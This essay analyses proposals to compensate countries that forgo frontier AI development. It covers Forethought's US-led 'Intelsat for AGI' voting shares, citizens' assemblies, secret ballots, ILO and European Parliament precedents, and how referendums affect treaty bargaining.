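Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project led by the United States to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its author describes the proposal as unfinished and is unsure of the details. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium set up in 1964, and called "Intelsat for AGI". The other founding members would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

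The plan would explicitly compensate countries for AI restraint. A country outside the project that agreed to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing". It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI-related goods, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

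Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including those about the fundamental parts of the model's rules, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

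A simplified version with four members shows how little power a large share of votes can give. Suppose the United States has 52 votes and three other states, A, B and C, have 18, 15 and 15. A member is decisive in a winning group if the group would lose without it. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the groups in which each member is decisive.

Under simple majority, the United States wins with or without the others. A, B and C are never decisive, although they hold 48% of the votes. If a decision needs 67 votes, there are seven winning groups:

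| Group in favour | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| US, A | 70 | US, A |
| US, B | 67 | US, B |
| US, C | 67 | US, C |
| US, A, B | 85 | US |
| US, A, C | 85 | US |
| US, B, C | 82 | US |
| US, A, B, C | 100 | US |

The right-hand column lists ten decisive positions. The United States has seven of them and A, B and C have one each, so A's three extra votes bring it no extra power. The higher threshold also gives each of the three less to bargain with than it might seem, because the United States needs only one of them and can choose whichever asks for the least.

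The three could avoid this by acting together. If they voted as a single bloc of 48, the bloc and the United States would each need the other, so they would have equal power. Forethought similarly recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. But each member of such a bloc could gain by leaving to make its own deal.

The eight smaller founders do better under Forethought's actual rules than in the four-member example. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision, and the United States would have to be one of them, because the others could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it. If enough other shareholders agreed, the United States would have about 25% of the decisive positions among the founders, and each of the other eight would have about 9%. Four of the eight together could block a change to the model's basic rules.

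This protection might matter a great deal, because the voting shares might not provide any. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and only the founders' rule would restrain it.

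A country that joined later, or that accepted restraint and stayed outside, would get little from either rule. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment. If 190 countries were in good standing, the half of their 10% that is split equally would give each of them less than 0.03% of the vote. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9% in total. Its government would fully control that vote and could promise it to anyone, but few would have a reason to seek such a small share.

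In the invented example, a seat like that would have a p of about 0 and probably an E close to 0. The government would still be missing almost all of the 30 it needed, and keeping the vote would be no better than giving it to a panel of citizens.

A vote may be worth more than its voting power implies, however. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation by the political scientist Barry O'Neill, who used a related measure to estimate that each permanent member of the Security Council had 19.6% of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2%. By that measure a temporary member's vote is hardly worth buying, yet the aid figures suggest that the United States has often paid for it. One reason is that Washington wants more than the minimum of nine votes. Dreher and colleagues cite research in which a unanimous resolution raised American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.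 The leader of an AI project might similarly pay for votes it did not strictly need if it wanted its rules to appear universally supported. The price would depend on how much the leader valued that appearance, which a small state could do little to influence.

### What governments asked for in 2026

If governments valued votes above other benefits, they might be expected to ask for them when consulted about AI. The largest recent consultation came before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the six months before the meeting, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

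Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things like computing power, data, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The South African site IT-Online gives the same ranking, but its text appears to come from a UN announcement, so it may not be independent confirmation.

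The result looks like evidence that governments want resources more than a say, but the form did not let them make that comparison. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reproduced the questions in its own submission. Respondents had to choose up to four priorities from a fixed list of seven:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
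- the interoperability of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

None of the seven themes is a vote or a seat in a decision-making body. A later question asked respondents to name issues the list had missed, but a ranking of the seven themes would not include their answers. The form also did not ask what a government would accept in return for giving up frontier AI. The ranking does show that governments care more about capacity, relative to safety, than the other groups do.

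In public statements, governments and the bodies that represent them tend to ask for both access to AI and a role in governing it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that AI was "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South, and insisted that a few large economies could not decide its governance alone (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). At the UN General Assembly in September, non-Western governments called for more access to AI capacity and a greater role in shaping the rules (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Turkey's president, for example, wanted a UN convention on AI.

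The two requests are connected, because a government needs expertise to use a vote well. The OECD argued in its submission that meaningful participation requires the capacity and knowledge to engage. A ministry without staff who can assess a proposed change to a model's rules may vote as a richer ally suggests, or sell its vote for less than it is worth. A state offering a seat could therefore make it more valuable by also paying for expert staff.

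Attendance in Geneva is weak evidence of how much governments value a seat. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue has no authority to turn its discussions into enforceable commitments. Governments could speak there, but they had no binding votes to trade, and sending a delegation cost them little.

In September, Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This suggests that a government worried about gatekeeping might want a vote on who gets access to the most capable systems and on what terms. A say over values would not cover those decisions.

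## Why a government cannot trade or threaten with its citizens' voice

A government that sells its vote on the Security Council has four powers over it. It can direct the vote, because its ambassador follows instructions. It can transfer the benefit, by promising the vote to another government. It can withhold the vote until it gets something in return. It can prove delivery, because the Council votes in public. A sale requires the powers to direct, transfer and prove delivery, while a threat may need only the power to withhold. If premise 3 is right, a government has none of these powers over a citizen-held voice.

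### The four powers and a citizens' assembly

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which met online in late 2021, is a useful test because it tried to represent the whole world. Its organisers used population data to pick 100 points on the map, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A local organisation near each point recruited people door to door and in the street. The organisers chose 100 members from this pool who matched the world's population by age, gender, education and views on climate change. The members deliberated for 68 hours over twelve weeks.

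No government could direct the members of the Global Assembly. The evaluation *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) defines a member as someone who "represented only themselves". A foreign ministry can recall an ambassador who disobeys, but no ministry had that power over the assembly's members.

Governments had little to transfer either. With 100 places for nearly 8 billion people, each member stood for almost 80 million. If the lottery points were drawn independently, a country of 50 million people had slightly less than an even chance of having any member. A designer could fix this by guaranteeing some places to each state that showed restraint on AI, but the places would still belong to whoever won the lottery. A minister could not hand them to an ally, whereas a shareholder in Forethought's proposed AI project could sell its equity.

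A government could not order assembly members to abstain, though it might try to keep the assembly out of its territory. It could also withhold money. The Scottish Government was among the funders who gave the 2021 assembly nearly $1 million, according to Participedia, and the Swiss foreign ministry helped pay for early work on the Citizens' Track, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. A government that paid most of an assembly's costs could threaten to stop, but other donors could take its place.

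### What the secret ballot prevents

Elections raise the same problem of proof. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, a 1956 article on how people make threats and promises believable, the economist Thomas Schelling points out that someone who buys a vote in a secret election cannot reliably check how the seller voted. The buyer may have to pay if the right candidate wins, whatever the seller did. Schelling adds that a compulsory secret ballot is a nuisance to someone who would like to sell a vote and a protection for someone who fears coercion.

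Ballot secrecy works only if it is compulsory. In his lecture *Rethinking Secret Ballots in the Age of the Internet*, Todd Davies distinguishes votes that only the voter can know from votes that the voter may choose to reveal. If voters can reveal their votes, they can sell them, and employers can demand to see them.

Until a 1958 reform made the ballot secret in Chile, parties printed their own ballot papers, so a landlord could tell how his workers voted. Many of them also depended on him for a house and a plot of land. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) compared areas where landlords had more and less control over their workers' votes. Before the reform, the areas with more control voted much more heavily for the right-wing parties that landowners traditionally supported. After it, the difference disappeared.

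The same two economists also collected weekly land prices from August 1956 to December 1960. Bengtsson (2024) reports that prices fell especially sharply after the reform in the regions where landlords had had the most control. Buyers had apparently been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land. An earlier paper, Robinson and Baland's *Land and Power*, distinguishes people who sell their own votes from people who sell the votes of others. A government that bargained with its citizens' places in an assembly would be selling the votes of others, as the landlords did, and a secret ballot would remove most of its ability to do so.

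Making payment depend on the result, as Schelling suggests, would not help much. Suppose a foreign company would gain 100 if an assembly recommended a certain rule, and the chance of this is 60%. A government offers to lobby its citizens in the assembly, which would raise the chance to 65%. This help is worth 5 to the company, so it could afford to pay about 7.7 if the assembly recommends the rule, since 65% of 7.7 is 5. However, the government would have a 60% chance of collecting the money without lobbying, so lobbying would add only about 0.4 to its expected payment. It would have little reason to lobby, and a company that saw this would not make the deal.

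The comparison with elections is imperfect because an assembly works mostly by talking. In 2021 members spent most of their time in groups of four to six, with a facilitator and a notetaker, so other people heard their opinions long before any final vote. Technology also weakens secrecy, since a voter can film a ballot with a phone, as Freedom to Tinker warned, and someone who joins an assembly from home could record the screen or have an official sitting beside them. ACE Project, a guide to running elections, recommends privacy screens at polling stations, but organisers cannot easily provide the same privacy in members' homes.

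Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Brennan and Pettit argue that people who vote openly have to be able to defend their choices, and that many modern societies can prevent bribery and intimidation without secrecy. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule cites figure skating, where judges favoured skaters from their own country more after their scores became anonymous, probably because the public could no longer spot corrupt marks. An assembly that published its reasons and the total vote, but not who voted which way, would keep some of this accountability, but reporters still could not tell whether a particular country's members had voted as a bloc.

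### How a government could interfere anyway

The easiest way for a government to influence an independent assembly would be to choose its members. The 2021 lottery picked places, but local organisations found the people. According to the Global Assembly, founding partners in nine countries, including one in China, recruited those organisations. A government could allow only friendly organisations to recruit, or frighten potential critics into staying away. An assembly on food systems and climate, held from January to March 2026, chose its 105 members by a similar method, with local partners working between two lotteries, according to Democracy Without Borders.

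Helping to choose a panel's members does not by itself give a government anything to trade. In early 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, where they serve in their personal capacity for three years, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments approved the list but have no right to tell the experts what to write. In the formula, helping to choose members raises *a*, the extent to which members share the government's aims. It raises *E*, the value in trade, only if the government can also promise what the members will do.

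Pressure on members after selection is more worrying. The evaluators of the 2021 assembly withheld the names of the six people who interviewed members in their first language, because a name could have revealed the member's country. Yet some members were easy to identify, such as the workers from China, India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo who read out the assembly's declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow (Bürgerrat, *Global Assembly demands climate action*, 2021). Staff from the local organisations were also often present during sessions. The organisers told them not to influence members, but in some countries a government could have made them report what they heard.

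A secret vote only partly protects such a member. John Stuart Mill observed in *Considerations on Representative Government* that where one person has enough power over another to dictate a vote, silence or an evasive answer looks like proof of disobedience. A frightened member may therefore vote as the government wishes even if nobody can check. The government would gain influence this way but would still struggle to convince a buyer that it had delivered the vote.

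A government can carry out a threat to bar organisers from its territory. If either China or India barred them, an assembly meant to represent humanity would lose nearly a fifth of it. An offering state that had staked its reputation on the assembly might make concessions to avoid this. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that a government can never withhold a citizen-held voice.

The threat is much cruder than a vote, however, because a government can vote against one rule and for another, while barring the organisers affects everything the assembly does. Once the government has carried out the threat, it can bargain only by promising to let them back in. Its power to bar them comes from controlling its borders, so it has that power whether or not it accepts AI restraint. If the assembly would meet without the deal, the power is already part of what the government keeps by walking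 away. If the assembly depends on the deal, the government would be threatening to refuse its own compensation. That would move the offering state only if it wanted to provide the compensation more than the government wanted to receive it. *The Global Climate Assembly* cites an argument by the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues that single-party states would find an assembly chosen by lottery less threatening than an elected world parliament. If they are right, a threat to bar such an assembly would also be less believable.

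### The control dilemma

The more a government controls its citizens' voice, the more useful that voice can be to the government, but the less it belongs to the citizens. In the rough numbers of the invented example, the government needed 30 more before it would accept restraint. A state seat was worth 35 to it (10 for influence and 25 in trade), and a free panel was worth 5. Let c be the share of the panel that the government controls. If both kinds of value rise linearly with c, the panel's influence is worth 5 + 5c and its value in trade is 25c.

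| Share under control (c) | Influence | Value in trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 0.83 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 35 |

The government accepts the offer only once it controls five of every six panel members, when the panel is in effect a state delegation. In practice, the value would not rise so smoothly, since a government that controlled a tenth of a panel might find no buyers.

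Control also destroys the benefits the government gets from the panel's independence, such as legitimacy or domestic credit. Suppose these are worth 40 with a free panel and nothing with a fully controlled one. A free panel is then worth 45 in total and a controlled one 35, so the government does better by not interfering. The break-even point is 30, the amount that full control adds to the panel's other value. A government that values independence at less than 30 has a reason to interfere, and would also find a free panel poor compensation.

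The offering state has no reason to prefer a citizen panel controlled by the citizens' own government. Other governments would count the panel's votes as that government's, and the offering state could get the same effect more easily by giving that government a seat.

### Worker and employer delegates at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, has faced this dilemma since the 1920s. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives each country four delegates to the annual conference, who vote individually: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government nominates the employer and worker delegates, but must choose them in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. The conference can refuse to admit a delegate, by two-thirds of the votes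 cast, if the nomination breaks this rule.

Governments have accepted that half of their country's votes may go against them. But they kept the other half, and they did not accept the workers' vote as compensation for giving up something else.

From 1923, other countries' workers objected every year at the ILO to Fascist Italy's worker delegate, because the state controlled the Italian unions. The employers and governments voted the objections down, arguing that Italy had no other workers' organisation to consult. Windmuller's *Soviet Employers in the ILO* describes how the employers came to regret this. In 1932 the French union leader Léon Jouhaux told the conference he hoped the Soviet Union would one day send the directors of its state industries as employer delegates, so that the workers could treat the employers' objections as the employers were treating theirs.

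The Soviet Union joined the International Labour Organization in 1934. At the conference of June 1936 its worker delegate could speak but not vote, because a country that names only one of its two non-government delegates loses that delegate's vote. Four months later, at a conference on shipping, the Soviet government also named an employer delegate, Alfred Kaulin, an official in the commissariat for water transport. This gave it both the employer's vote and the worker's. The shipowners complained that such nominations would give "an undue preponderance of votes to certain Governments".

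The secretariat defended Kaulin, arguing that a state could be an employer as well as a government, and that the ILO could tell the two apart. H. C. Oersted, the Danish leader of the employers, called this distinction subtle but indefensible, and asked for a ruling from the Permanent Court of International Justice. In January 1938 a committee of fifteen rejected the idea by 8 votes to 7, with all five government members against it. Days later the ILO's governing body confirmed the decision by 20 votes to 8.

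Windmuller attributes the governments' votes to the approach of war. Germany had already left the ILO, Italy had just announced that it would, and the Western democracies did not want to offend a possible ally over what seemed a small matter. A Czechoslovak worker representative asked whether it was wise to do something that might make the Soviet Union leave. The Soviet government had apparently lost interest by then, as it attended no more meetings until it rejoined in 1954.

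A rule protecting the members' independence is weakest against the governments whose participation matters most, and this could be a problem for AI restraint too. An offering state would most want to keep the countries with the strongest AI programmes in the agreement, so if one of them took over its citizens' places, the offering state might tolerate it for the same reason that the ILO's governments tolerated Kaulin.

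The dispute returned with the Cold War. In 1951 government, employer and worker delegates from Eastern Europe all gave much the same speech, according to The Spectator's *Moscow Hand-outs*. When the Soviet Union came back in 1954, McGrath, an employer delegate, told the conference that Russia had no free employers or workers and that its delegates represented the government and the Communist Party, as The Press' *Communists in I.L.O* (1954) reported. The Soviet adviser Amazasp Arutiunian replied that it was "entirely unacceptable" to require employers' representatives to be capitalists. Seven communist countries attended that year, counting Byelorussia and Ukraine, which were separate members. Complete delegations would have given them 28 votes cast the same way, compared with 14 for their governments alone.

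The conference at first refused the Eastern European employers a vote in its committees while it considered their credentials, according to *Soviet Russia and the ILO*. Attempts to exclude them altogether failed, but the quarrel did lasting damage. In 1975 the United States, which paid about a quarter of the ILO's budget, gave notice that it would leave, partly because of the loss of independent worker and employer representation. It was out of the organisation from 1977 to 1980.

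Windmuller records no case of a government selling the vote of its worker or employer delegate. The Soviet government gained more influence for its own position, but its delegates came under suspicion as a result. A government can also unintentionally blur the line between its own representation and that of employers. After Britain nationalised its coal mines, the government was also the employer and so had double representation on the ILO's coal committee, as The Spectator (1947) noted.

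A one-party state can lose control of what its delegates say abroad, as Poland did in 1981. Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the independent union Solidarity, came to the ILO meeting in Geneva as a member of Poland's delegation. He held a press conference that displayed his union's independence and embarrassed Moscow, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow faces double embarrassment at ILO meeting in Geneva*. The ILO gave him a platform that his government could not control, but it could not protect him at home, where the government declared martial law that December and interned him.

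### National groups in the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament are more like citizens than ambassadors. Voters have elected them directly since 1979, and under European law they vote individually and may not accept binding instructions. They sit with political allies from other countries, so a German Christian Democrat sits with Spanish conservatives rather than with German Social Democrats.

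The European Parliament publishes how each member voted on the final text of a law, so members can easily prove that they voted as promised. This could make their votes easier to trade. Vermeule mentions a similar effect in the US Congress, where "earmarks" (spending for particular local projects) increased after Congress began publishing who had obtained them, partly because interest groups could check more easily whether legislators had kept their promises. But a European government still cannot direct how most of its country's members vote.

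The political scientist Simon Hix and the economists Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland analysed thousands of recorded votes from the European Parliament's first decades as an elected body. Members voted mostly with their political group, and voting by nationality became less common over time. Hix also found that when the group and a member's national party disagreed, the national party usually had more influence. The national party often controls who stands at the next election and how high each candidate appears on the list. A prime minister who leads a party can therefore influence its members of the Parliament, but not those from opposition parties, who often hold most of the country's seats.

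Members of the European Parliament can hurt their own country's government. In September 2018 the Parliament voted by 448 to 197 to start a procedure against Hungary for endangering the rule of law. Members from Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party voted against it, while Hungarian opposition members helped pass it. Orbán could not have promised Hungary's votes to anyone, because some of Hungary's members opposed him.

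A government can still get what it wants when its people agree with it. In 2001 Germany turned against a proposed European law on company takeovers, which its industry feared would expose German firms to foreign buyers. The other governments wanted the law, but the European Parliament rejected it on a tied vote of 273 to 273. Almost all the German members voted against it, including Christian Democrats who opposed the government in Berlin. Their votes helped Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government, which might have lobbied them but could not have traded their votes to a country that wanted the law, since most of them had their own reasons for opposing it.

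European governments also keep a separate vote in the Council of the European Union, where ministers follow their government's line, so they can still bargain. Most European laws need the approval of both the Council and the European Parliament. As at the ILO, the citizens' vote is in addition to the state's vote. An assembly with no state seat would give a government less than it already has in either organisation.

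### Whether the say can depend on restraint

Like any other benefit, a say for citizens counts as compensation only if a state that refuses restraint doesn't get it. The state offering it must also be able to withdraw it from a state that breaks its promise.

The values in a model are hard to reserve for the countries that accept restraint, because a developer usually sells much the same model in many countries. If an assembly persuades a developer to write better rules on religion or political argument, users in a country that refused restraint get the better rules too. Suppose a government expects a worldwide assembly to improve foreign models by an amount worth 20 to it, and only 2 of that depends on its own citizens taking part. If it refuses restraint, it loses 2 but keeps 18 and its frontier programme. The rest of its citizens' gain comes from other countries' restraint, so the government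 has the usual temptation to free-ride.

The same is true of part of a state seat's value. When a board of governments approves a rule, the rule also affects countries without a seat. But a government that refused the agreement would lose its vote and whatever it could get by trading it, worth 25 in the invented example. Leverage is the part of a seat's value that is easiest to reserve for states that keep the agreement.

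A developer could make the values excludable by writing separate rules for each country. Citizens of a state that accepted restraint would decide how the model behaved there, and users in a state that refused would get the developer's standard version. This would solve the free-rider problem for anything that can vary by country, such as local history or the school curriculum, but not for rules against catastrophic misuse, which have to be the same everywhere. It would also bring back the problem that a government may be able to get local settings from a developer without accepting restraint. An offering state could also deny refusing countries any access to its models, but then most of the pressure would come from the loss of access.

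Withdrawing citizens' say after a breach is even harder to justify. Citizens chosen by lottery did not decide to restart a secret training run, and many might oppose it. If the organisers expelled them, the assembly would exclude the people of a country that was building dangerous AI, and could no longer claim to represent everyone. The threat would be hard to believe because the offering state would lose much of what it wanted from the assembly. It would also have little effect on a government that did not value its citizens' say.

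International organisations have reluctantly punished peoples for what their governments did. The ILO takes away the vote of a country that falls two years behind on its contributions, and the ILO's constitution makes no exception for the worker and employer delegates. The ILO's conference can restore the vote if the country could not help falling behind.

The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Court of Human Rights, faced a harder choice over Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia boycotted the assembly and later stopped paying its contributions. When the assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019, supporters argued that driving Russia out would deprive more than 140 million people of access to the court. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion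 of Ukraine, and Russians can no longer complain to the court about anything their government has done since September 2022. The Council could expel a member, but it took a major war to do so, and the Russian government had shown little sign of valuing its citizens' access to the court.

Schelling's work suggests that a series of small penalties can be more credible than one threat that would hurt both sides badly, because the threatener can show with the first few that it will carry out the rest. A state offering participation could first suspend a country's right to propose topics, then its places in new assemblies, and expel sitting members only as a last resort. These steps would make the threat more believable, but would not make a government care about losing something it did not value.

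The offering state can also break its side of the deal by ignoring what the citizens recommend. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level to act on an assembly's conclusions. They find it hard to point to any concrete impact of the global climate assembly beyond its value to participants. Curato and colleagues judge the assembly more favorably, crediting it with significant first steps as an actor in climate governance and with concrete effects on its members' lives, though Curato chaired one of its advisory committees. Neither account gives a government much reason to expect that a similar assembly on AI would change a model's rules.

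Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five possible forms for citizens' assemblies on AI. In one, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. Such an assembly would comment on what officials and experts had done, but the developer could carry on as before. Even a government that wanted to honour the result might have no legal power to make a private company follow it.

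A state with a seat can respond when others ignore it. It can vote against the next proposal, hold up a budget or, as a last resort, leave the agreement and start building again. Members of an assembly can only complain in public. The agreement could allow their government to act for them, for example by letting a forgoing state resume its programme on four months' notice whenever a developer rejected the assembly's recommendations without giving reasons. The developer would then risk something by ignoring the assembly. But the government would hold the power to resume, so it could threaten to use it when the developer rejected advice the government liked and stay silent when the developer rejected other advice.

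## When a public that can say no strengthens its government

Premise 2 of the argument holds that citizens' say gives their government leverage only if the government can direct, trade or withhold it. Bargaining theory has a well-known counterexample. A negotiator may get a better deal if he can show that people at home would reject a worse one and that he cannot overrule them. He gains this leverage because he does not control them.

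### How losing control can help

Schelling made the point in the 1956 essay that also discusses secret ballots and later became part of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

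The seller could pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling adds that bets with many people would be much harder to undo. An electorate is an extreme case, since a foreign government cannot buy out millions of voters one by one.

Governments can limit what they can concede through laws as well as votes. If Congress has restricted what American negotiators may offer and will not meet again in time to change the law, the other side has to treat that limit as fixed. But the tactic fails if the other side cannot see the limit, and two governments that both use it may end up with no deal.

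The political scientist Putnam (1988) built a general account of diplomacy on this idea. Each leader negotiates at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with the parties, ministries and interest groups at home. The "win-set" is the set of agreements that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, so a larger win-set makes agreement more likely. It also lets the other side push for more, because the negotiator could get a worse deal approved at home.

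Suppose the terms of AI restraint run from 0 to 100, where higher is better for the forgoing state. The offering state will accept 60 or less. The forgoing government will accept 30 or more, so 30 is its walk-away value. If the two split the difference, they settle at 45. Now suppose the forgoing state's public must ratify the deal.

| Least the public will accept | Deals both sides could accept | Even split |
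|---|---|---|
| No public vote | 30 to 60 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 to 60 | 55 |
| 65 | None | No deal |

A moderately demanding public gains the government 10 points, while a very demanding one leaves it with the 30 it had before.

The figure of 55 is generous because it is calculated as if the government's own minimum had risen to 50. Ministers would still privately accept 30, and the offering state may know that. If the vote only rules out deals below 50, the two sides might settle at 50, the permitted point nearest to their original 45. The vote would then gain the government 5 points, or nothing if the public were willing to accept 45 or less.

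Governments also don't usually know the public's minimum. Suppose it might be either 50 or 65. Without a vote, the government gets 45 for certain. With a vote, it gets 55 if the minimum is 50, and 30 if the minimum is 65. It should want the vote only if the chance of the lower minimum is above 60%, or above 75% if that minimum would lead to a deal at 50 instead of 55. The embarrassment of losing a referendum would raise these thresholds.

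Putnam reports that the leaders who negotiated an economic bargain at Bonn in 1978 were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. A government may have to offer more if ratification is in doubt, because the other side will want compensation for the risk. Ideally, a government convinces the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that one slightly worse for itself would fail. President Carter did this before Bonn by sending the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to see the German chancellor. Carter persuaded the chancellor that ending American oil price controls at once was politically impossible but that ending them by 1981 was possible.

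### Denmark, Ireland and Greece

In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 50.7% to 49.3%. All twelve member states had to ratify the treaty, so the other eleven had to satisfy Denmark or find a way to go on without it. Seven of the eight parties in the Danish parliament then agreed on a joint list of demands, from which the other governments could judge what might win a second vote. At a summit in Edinburgh that December, those governments accepted that Denmark would stay out of the single currency, defence cooperation and some joint decisions on justice and policing, and that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship. Danish voters approved the treaty in May 1993, with 56.7% in favour.

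The concessions were smaller than they look, since a protocol to the original treaty already let Denmark stay out of the single currency. It is also unclear whether the Danish government gained. Ministers had supported the whole treaty, and the exemptions kept them out of decisions they wanted to take part in. Later governments asked voters to give up or loosen an exemption in 2000, 2015 and 2022, and succeeded only in 2022, on defence. In the worked example, the government and its public both want a higher number, but the Danish public won exemptions that its government would rather not have had.

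Ireland voted against the Lisbon Treaty, the EU's next major reform, by 53.4% to 46.6% in June 2008. This treaty also had to be ratified by every member state. The other governments agreed to drop a planned cut in the number of European commissioners, so that Ireland would keep its own. They also gave legal guarantees that the treaty would not affect Ireland's control of taxation, constitutional protection of the unborn or military neutrality. In a second referendum in October 2009, 67.1% voted in favour.

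The guarantees mostly confirmed that the treaty did not do what some voters had feared. The promise about commissioners was a real change, though it applied to every member state. The financial crisis also struck between the two votes and made a quarrel with the rest of the EU look more dangerous, so the swing in opinion does not measure what the concessions were worth.

The Greek vote of July 2015 did not help the government that called it. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras asked voters to reject the creditors' conditions for further loans to strengthen his position in the talks, and 61.3% did so. Eight days later he accepted the outline of a new loan programme of up to €86 billion. It included pension and tax changes like those the voters had rejected, closer supervision by the creditors, and a fund of state assets meant to raise €50 billion. The creditors later eased the budget targets for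 the first few years, but largely because the Greek economy had worsened.

By the day of the vote, the Greek government had closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Polls showed that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so the creditors had good reason to doubt that the public would choose leaving it over a hard deal. Putnam's account predicts this, because people who would suffer badly without an agreement will accept a wide range of terms. The creditors were also less anxious for a deal than Denmark's partners had been, and Germany's finance ministry had suggested that Greece leave the euro for a time. The voters could not block the new terms, because they had voted on an offer that had already lapsed and the Greek parliament approved the new one without asking them again. Like Tsipras, the German government had a public at home to answer to, since its parliament had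 to approve any new loans.

### How often tied hands pay

Three famous votes are weak evidence of how often the tactic works, partly because a constraint may change a deal before anyone votes. Political scientists have looked for the effect across whole negotiations, mostly in the EU, where they can compare many governments bargaining over the same text.

Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, studied the talks that led to the EU's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, in which the fifteen governments dropped 39 of their 79 initial proposals. They measured how much closer the final treaty was to each government's wishes than the first draft had been, using a scale on which a point is roughly the value of getting its way on one proposal. A government gained about 11.6 points for each policy area in which both it and the members of parliament whose votes it needed preferred to leave things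 as they were. It gained a little under 6 points for each area in which only one of them did. Denmark gained about twice as much as Germany, although their preferences were broadly similar overall. The estimates are rough because they rest on fifteen countries.

Slapin, another political scientist who studied the Amsterdam talks, also concluded that ratification constraints at home seemed to strengthen states' bargaining positions. Large states did no better than average.

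These gains came from removing proposals from a treaty. A reluctant parliament or public can help a government get an obligation dropped, as the Danes did, but a forgoing state wants compensation for accepting one. The offering state could not exempt it from AI restraint without defeating the purpose of the offer. A public veto would instead have to help the forgoing state win more money, access or security, and the Amsterdam results are weaker evidence that it can.

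The EU's failed constitution offers a more direct test of referendums. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, compared nine countries that had committed to a referendum before the talks ended in June 2004 with sixteen that had not. On the issues that changed in the last stage, the referendum countries gained 1.11 points on average and the others gained 0.94, but this difference could easily be due to chance. On issues that experts thought vital to a government, the referendum countries did slightly worse, losing 0.22 points while the others lost 0.09.

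The pattern was clearer once Hug and Schulz took account of what voters wanted. Among the referendum countries, those with more sceptical electorates gained more. By their estimate, a referendum country with the most sceptical voters in the sample would gain about 2.3 points, and one with the most favourable voters would lose more than 1 point. A referendum that everyone expects the government to win may therefore be worse than none. But the difference between countries with and without referendums was not statistically significant in their simplest comparison, and it disappeared when they measured last-stage gains differently. They also judged, before Ireland voted on Lisbon, that renegotiations after earlier rejections had produced negligible changes, if any.

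Outside treaty-making the results are mixed. *Nash versus Schelling* (Bailer and Schneider, 2006) tested the idea on ordinary EU laws and found that models that included constraints at home predicted the outcomes little better than a standard bargaining model that ignored them. In one of the disputes, Belgium and France were under heavy pressure from their chocolate makers to keep vegetable fats other than cocoa butter out of chocolate. They delayed the law for years, but the EU eventually allowed the fats. One likely reason for the difference is that a treaty needs every government's agreement, while most EU laws need only a large majority, so the other governments can outvote a minister who is constrained at home. In trade, *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) credits the EU's frequent successes against the United States to institutions that limit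 what its negotiators can concede.

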